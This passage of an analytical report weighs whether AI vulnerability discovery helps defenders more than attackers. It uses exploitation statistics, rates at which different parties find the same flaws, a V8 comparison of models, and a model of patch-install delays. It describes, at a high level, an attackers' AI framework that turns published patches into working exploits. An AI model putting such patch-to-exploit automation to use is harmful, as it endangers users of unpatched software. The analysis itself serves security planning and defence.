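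The analysts think the difference in severity mostly reflects where researchers point their agents. A team that pays for an AI search will usually choose important software, where a flaw is more likely to be serious. GTIG also warns that public data undercounts flaws found by AI, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE number.

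### A count from outside Google

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found less cause for alarm in the first half of 2026. For *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), he checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI against VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, chance alone could easily put that figure anywhere between 0.7% and 2.2%.

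Garrity also counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. That was close to the counts for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of new CVE entries had grown by 45% in six months. If every new disclosure gave attackers the same opportunity, early exploitation should have grown too. This is the best statistical evidence that the increase in reports has not caused a matching increase in attacks.

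The evidence is early, though. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the largest AI bug-finding programmes began only in April and May. Reports of exploitation often arrive months after a flaw becomes public. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80. His total of 495 exploited flaws can't be compared with GTIG's 141, because it includes many from earlier years.

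A falling share of exploited flaws may also be a poor measure of attackers' activity. When a company starts to publish many flaws that it found and fixed itself, the share that attackers exploit falls even if they attack just as often. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports that Chrome's updates credited a handful of flaws to Google itself in early April 2026 and 100 in the update of 5 May. Neither study measures the number of successful attacks, which is what matters to victims.

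The figures also omit much of the defenders' work. Anthropic said that its bug-finding project, Glasswing, had produced 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries. The figures also exclude the flaws that Big Sleep and CodeMender catch in Chrome's code before release. Nobody can count the attacks that defenders prevented by fixing flaws, so the case for a defender's advantage has to rest partly on how fixing a flaw affects attackers.

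### How often attackers would have found the same flaw

Fixing a flaw hurts attackers only if they already knew about it or would have found it later. If attackers and defenders always found different flaws, defenders could fix thousands of them without preventing any attacks.

Researchers tried to measure this overlap before AI agents could find bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 privately held zero-day exploits, estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in one year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% are found by at least two parties within a year.

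The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. People who report bugs to the same company often look in the same places, so they find the same bugs more often than an exploit seller and the general public do. By either estimate, most repairs would have removed a flaw that nobody else would have found that year.

Google's July 2026 test on V8 suggests a much larger overlap between AI models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 issues, and the two other models in the test both missed only ten of them, a figure that ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, also reports. The remaining 45, or 82%, were each found by at least one of the other models. Attackers with a similar model could presumably find many of the same issues, which makes repairing them more worthwhile.

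But the figure is only suggestive. One of the other models was Google's ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash, a close relative of Flash Cyber. It found 47 issues, so it could account for all 45 shared ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Based on the published counts, its overlap with Flash Cyber could be as low as zero or as high as 36 of the 55, or 65%. Google would have to publish the overlap for each pair of models to settle this.

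The three models also searched the same code, whereas attackers choose their own targets, and many have no interest in V8. Some of the 55 issues may be useless for an attack. On the other hand, the other models might have found the ten issues that only Flash Cyber found if they had made more attempts.

The more often different parties find the same flaws, the more dangerous it is to delay a repair, because someone else may find the flaw first. Suppose other parties would find 20% of flaws within a year, at a steady rate. They would find about 5% in the 90 days that Google Project Zero normally allows for a repair. If the yearly figure were 82%, as in the V8 test, they would find about a third in 90 days and 13% in 30 days.

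Project Zero will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws, but it will be hard on volunteers like FFmpeg's, who already struggled with 90 days.

### How patches help attackers

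Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed how quickly a language model can turn a published patch into an exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has now found attackers using AI for the same purpose.

On 16 November 2026, Google Cloud published GTIG's findings about an attackers' framework that watches popular web applications for patches, looks for the flaw each one fixes, and writes and launches an exploit without human help. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that two months earlier GTIG had not yet seen any fully autonomous attacks of this kind. The server that held the framework also held data stolen from victims, so its operator was attacking real targets, but the data doesn't show which thefts the framework carried out.

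GTIG thinks n-days may be more efficient for attackers than zero-days because a patch limits how much code the model has to study. Big Sleep had much the same advantage when it started from recent changes to SQLite. AFuzz showed that a published report can also be used to find flaws that nobody has fixed.

Automated attacks still have weaknesses. According to GTIG, as reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. GTIG also sees many AI-written exploits that do not work. But an attacker who can try every new patch against thousands of websites can tolerate a high failure rate.

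A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found the flaw, and BeyondTrust's customers learned of it in February 2026. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that one group was exploiting it within four days of the disclosure and that five more followed within a week. If attackers would soon have found the flaw on their own, the disclosure protected everyone who patched in time, but otherwise it alerted attackers to a flaw they would have missed or found much later. GTIG calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

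### How quickly users install a fix

A patch's value depends heavily on how the software gets updated. Chrome downloads new versions automatically and switches to them when the user restarts the browser, so no other company has to act first.

SQLite has no such system. A single computer can contain many copies of it, each inside a different product, and users have to wait for each product's maker to update its copy, as Fedora's users did in 2025. Some makers never send an update, perhaps because they have stopped supporting the product.

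A rough calculation shows how installation delays and the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find affect whether a public fix reduces the danger to users. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found a flaw themselves, and *T* the number of days they could then have used it before anyone noticed. If defenders leave the flaw alone, each user can expect *pT* days of danger. If defenders publish a fix, let *q* be the chance that attackers turn the patch into an exploit, and *d* the number of days a user takes to install it. The user can then expect *qd* days of danger, so the fix reduces the danger if *qd* is less than *pT*.

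The table assumes that attackers could have used a secret flaw for two years and that they exploit every patch at once (*q* = 1). The installation times are invented too.

| Chance that attackers would have found the flaw | Days of danger with no fix | With a fix that takes 10 days to install | With a fix that takes 100 days to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 20% | 146 | 10 | 100 |
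| 80% | 584 | 10 | 100 |

A fix for a self-updating browser reduces the danger in every row. A fix for a library buried in other products increases it in the first row, because slow users face an attack that probably would never have happened without the fix. In reality, attackers exploit very few patches. If they exploited one in ten, the last column would fall to 10 days and the fix would help in every row. Tools like the framework that GTIG found in November raise *q*, which makes slow updates more dangerous.

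Defenders still have reason to disclose flaws, because they usually can't know whether attackers already have one, and a repair keeps protecting users after they install it. But the calculation suggests that an hour spent speeding up updates may sometimes protect more people than an hour spent finding another bug. Garrity writes that the latest directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Someone using a product with an embedded copy of SQLite can't do that until the product's maker has an update ready.

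### The case for a lasting advantage

Defenders can read all the code of their own products and search it for flaws before release. The Next Web reports that a record number of flaws are being found and that software makers now find many of them in their own products, which is the result these advantages should produce.

The most ambitious form of the argument is that a program contains a finite number of bugs, so defenders and attackers will both eventually run short of them. Suppose developers add 100 exploitable flaws to a program each year, and defenders find and fix 10% of the existing flaws. The total settles at 1,000, where the 100 repairs equal the 100 additions. Now suppose AI catches 80 of the 100 new flaws before release and helps defenders find and fix half of the existing ones each year. The total eventually settles at 40.

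Getting there would take time, with 520 flaws remaining after one year and 100 after four. Meanwhile, defenders would publish hundreds of patches that attackers could study. Google's security managers expect such a period. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, predicts that code will become harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition "a critical window of risk".

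The V8 test gives a hint of how many bugs are left. If one search finds *a* bugs, an independent search finds *b*, and *m* bugs turn up in both, the total is about *ab*/*m*. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Google's two models found 55 and 47 issues. If they shared 45 of them, the estimated total is 55 × 47 / 45, or about 57. The models would have found 57 different issues between them, so V8 would have had almost no bugs left for them to find.

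The estimate is almost certainly too low, because related models tend to miss the same bugs. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep and Fuzzilli together kept finding V8 vulnerabilities that led to fixes. The method also counts only bugs that current models can find. A better model can uncover old flaws that all earlier models missed, so a program that seems nearly clean one year may have hundreds of known flaws the next.

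Garrity thinks that, for now, wider access to the best models helps defenders more than attackers. His data for early 2026 support this reasonably well, but they cannot show whether it will remain true once attackers routinely use these models.

### The case against it

Attackers don't need a large share of the flaws, because they can wait for defenders to publish patches and then target the victims who update most slowly. The more flaws defenders fix, the more patches attackers can study, and an automated framework can test all of them with little effort. GTIG's figures fit this explanation because most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that already had a patch.

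The supply of bugs may not run out either. If developers used AI to write ten times as much code and made mistakes at the same rate, the program in the example above would settle at 400 flaws instead of 40. That is still fewer than 1,000, but attackers would also have better tools for finding the remaining flaws.

Many intrusions don't depend on new flaws, and neither Big Sleep nor CodeMender can stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. Google's analysts write that attackers who use AI frameworks still rely on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

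The advantage is weakest for equipment that few people maintain. Appliances at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, accounted for 14% of the flaws attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, and GTIG rated more than 65% of these high or critical. Their owners often can't inspect or repair the code themselves. If the maker has stopped issuing updates, publishing another flaw helps attackers and gives the owner only a reason to replace the device.
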